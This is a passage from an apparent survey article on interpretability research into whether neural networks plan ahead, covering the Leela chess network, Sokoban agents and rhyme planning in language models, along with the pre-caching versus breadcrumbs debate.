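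Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good first moves, each of which the network chose about half the time. Disturbing the third move's square in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other, so information about both lines affects the choice. This could be because the network compares the lines, or because each line separately adds to the score of its own first move. In the second case, weakening one move would still strengthen the other, because the probabilities have to sum to one. Cruz found that the layer-12 head appeared to carry information along each line independently, which fits the second, simpler explanation, and could not rule out that the network relies on sophisticated pattern matching.

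The LessWrong post *evidence against learned search in a chess playing neural* uses a stricter standard taken from human players, for whom calculation means making moves in their heads, observing the resulting position and evaluating it. Neither Jenner and colleagues nor Cruz showed that Leela's network constructs and evaluates later positions in this way.

### When the network finds the right move and plays another

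Sandmann and colleagues found that look-ahead does not always determine the move. They converted the activations after each layer directly into move probabilities, skipping the remaining layers. The full network solved 88.6% of 10,000 puzzles. In many of the puzzles it failed, an earlier layer had favoured the correct move, but later layers replaced it.

They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated the earlier tests. A probe could still read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles, and the same attention weight in layer 12 still affected the correct move's probability. But the late layers increasingly favoured safe moves, and 87.3% of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice. After the researchers changed the layer 13 activations to put less emphasis on reducing the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.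 With the same change, it also solved about a third of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before, so the change did more than restore lost answers.

Leela's network also estimates the chance of winning. When the researchers gave it the positions after the two moves as separate inputs, it estimated a better chance of winning after the correct move in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles. Yet it did not choose that move in a single pass from the starting position. The search program compares these positions explicitly, and with enough search the full engine recovered the solutions.

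### Plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid with walls. The agent can push boxes but not pull them, so one bad push may make a level unsolvable. Two groups studied recurrent networks with the same design. Each network runs its three layers three times before each move and carries its activations over to the next step. The networks learned from rewards, without a built-in simulator of the game.

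In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained one set of linear probes to predict, for each square, which direction the agent would next push a box off it, if it ever did. A second set predicted the direction from which the agent itself would next enter the square. When drawn as arrows, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

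The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's "never" vector to the activations for squares on the short route, and its vector for a direction of movement to those at the start of the long route. At the most effective layer, the agent solved the level by the long route in 98.8% of cases when they edited its own path and 80.6% when they edited a box's path. Edits with random probes succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, respectively. This evidence is of the same kind as the disc edits in Othello-GPT, except that the edited information concerns the future.

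Taufeeque et al. (2024) found that a probe of a game-playing network could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Making the network wait six steps before its first move raised its success rate by 4.7%, and its plans became longer and more accurate while it waited. They looked for a value attached to each plan but did not find one, and concluded with low confidence that the network does not search by their definition.

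Bush and colleagues were more inclined to see search, because in some levels the agent started with an unworkable route and replaced it with a better one. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains how this can happen. The network extends routes forward from boxes and backward from targets. Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a route and erase part of it. When two routes would push a box in different directions from the same square, the stronger activation suppresses the weaker. In a level with two equally good routes, cutting the connections responsible for this suppression left both routes active.

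Of all this evidence, this mechanism comes closest to comparing branches, but it still differs from choosing the branch with the best predicted outcome. The agent loses some reward with every step, yet the activations do not reflect the length of a route. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route connects a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They regard the activations as similar to a value function, an estimate of how good each action is, because positive signals spread from targets and negative ones from obstacles. The network can therefore reject a route that leads into a wall, but nobody has found it calculating how much reward each workable route would bring.

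### How these networks differ from Othello-GPT

Leela's network and the Sokoban agents receive the full position as input, so they don't have to work it out from a list of moves. For this reason, Jenner and colleagues call their result orthogonal to the work on board tracking. A network could track the board perfectly without looking ahead, and a network that receives the board as input could look ahead without having to track it.

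Their training also favors looking ahead. The Sokoban agents earn rewards for solving levels, and Leela's network learns to reproduce the results of a search that has already explored future moves. The main Othello-GPT, however, was trained on games of random legal moves. Since no plan guides those moves, guessing what a player intends to do later can't improve its predictions.

Language models are somewhere in between. Their pretraining rewards only prediction, but much of the text comes from people who were planning ahead. A poet may choose a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it, so a model that infers the rhyme early can predict the words before it more accurately.

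### Rhymes chosen before the line is written

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested Claude 3.5 Haiku for planning with a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses the example to distinguish improvising, where a model looks for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word of the second line, from planning, where it chooses the rhyme first and writes towards it.

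Claude's features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also promoted words leading up to the rhyme, such as "like". When researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model reworded the line to end in "habit". In 25 other poems, they added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the new line ended with the chosen word 70% of the time. In one of these poems, the first line ended in "light" and the model's original second line ended in "night". With the "green" features added, the model instead wrote about a meadow's "verdant green".

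The edits changed the wording well before the end of the line, so the features affect more than the last word. However, the model continued towards "green" even though it does not rhyme with "light", so this experiment gives no sign that the model checks a planned word against the rhyme before using it. Finding both "rabbit" and "habit" also does not show how the model chose between them.

Work on open models divides planning a rhyme into two parts. In forward planning, the model represents the coming rhyme before it starts the line, and in backward planning, this representation influences the words leading up to the rhyme. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights.

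*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found clear evidence of only the first part in the Qwen-3 models. Steering the rhyme features towards a new rhyme changed the final word in the models with 8 to 14 billion weights. The researchers then removed the steering and had the models finish lines they had begun under it. The models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, which should have happened less often if the words written under steering led firmly towards the new rhyme. The figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers used only couplets that the models had originally rhymed correctly. Many lines can also end in several different words, so a weak effect on the wording does not rule out planning.

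*Where's the Plan?* (2026) requires more than a successful probe. It counts a location in the model as a causally active planning site only if replacing the activations there changes the output to a different rhyme.

### Preparation or by-product?

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two reasons why a model's activations may contain information about later words. One is *pre-caching*, where training rewarded the model for preparing that information in advance. The other is *breadcrumbs*, where information that helps with the next token also happens to help with later ones. To separate the two, they compared ordinary training with myopic training, which removes the pressure to pre-cache.

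They first built a task that requires preparation. At each position n, the network receives a random number xₙ and usually has to output it unchanged. With probability p, it must instead output

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

A two-layer network can do this well by computing each sine as the number arrives and adding up the stored results when it needs them. When p was 0.01, each sine had about a 90% chance of never being needed. Ordinary training still produced a normalised error of only 0.096, compared with 1.10 for myopic training and 1.26 for always answering zero. Linear probes confirmed that the ordinary networks computed the sines in advance.

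On natural text, myopic training hurt the performance of small models such as GPT-2 much less, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. The effect was more noticeable in the larger Pythia 2.8B. Size is probably not the only factor, since Rofin and colleagues found a clear gap between myopic and ordinary training in small models trained on children's stories. Wu and colleagues measured the total benefit of preparation, so their results cannot show which later words a model prepares for or whether it has anything like a plan.

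### How far ahead, how many alternatives, how general?

The look-ahead distances are hard to compare. Fifty Sokoban steps may include long walks through open squares, while seven chess moves can involve several difficult choices, and a couplet requires a model to maintain one target for a single line. The distance also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compared models trained to generate strings from a grammar with models trained to find paths. Information about later outputs faded quickly in the grammar models and lasted much longer in the path-finding models.

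A model can seem to have a firm plan late in a text partly because its earlier output has narrowed the choices. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) asked a Llama and a Qwen model to generate random samples and used their activations to predict later tokens. The predictions were much weaker for tokens further ahead. But as the models wrote more, the share of variation the predictions explained rose to nearly 0.8 for Llama and close to 1 for Qwen.

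Some evidence suggests that language models represent alternatives. In the path-finding experiment, models trained on short paths held 7.6 times as much information about a correct branch they did not take as about an unrelated decoy. On long paths the ratio was only 1.45. These results, like the "habit" features in Claude and the second line in Leela, show that a network can represent an option it does not choose, but not that it estimated where each option would lead and chose on that basis.

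The mechanisms are unlikely to carry over. Leela has attention heads for the movements of chess pieces, and the Sokoban agent extends its routes across neighbouring squares. Language models have no equivalent of either for most text. The evidence of planning in language models also depends heavily on rhyme, which is convenient to study because the end of a line has a clear target. An argument or a computer program may have many acceptable endings, so researchers would first have to identify what the model was aiming for.

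Interventions on both game networks and language models provide evidence that information about a later output can affect the present one. But none of these studies shows a language model comparing branches by their outcomes within a forward pass. To test for this directly, researchers could find two possible endings in the model's activations, change the prompt so that only one still serves the goal, and check whether an internal estimate of their value changes the model's choice. The rhyme experiments used Claude 3.5 Haiku and open models with up to 32 billion weights, so they don't show whether the strongest models of late 2026 would pass this test.
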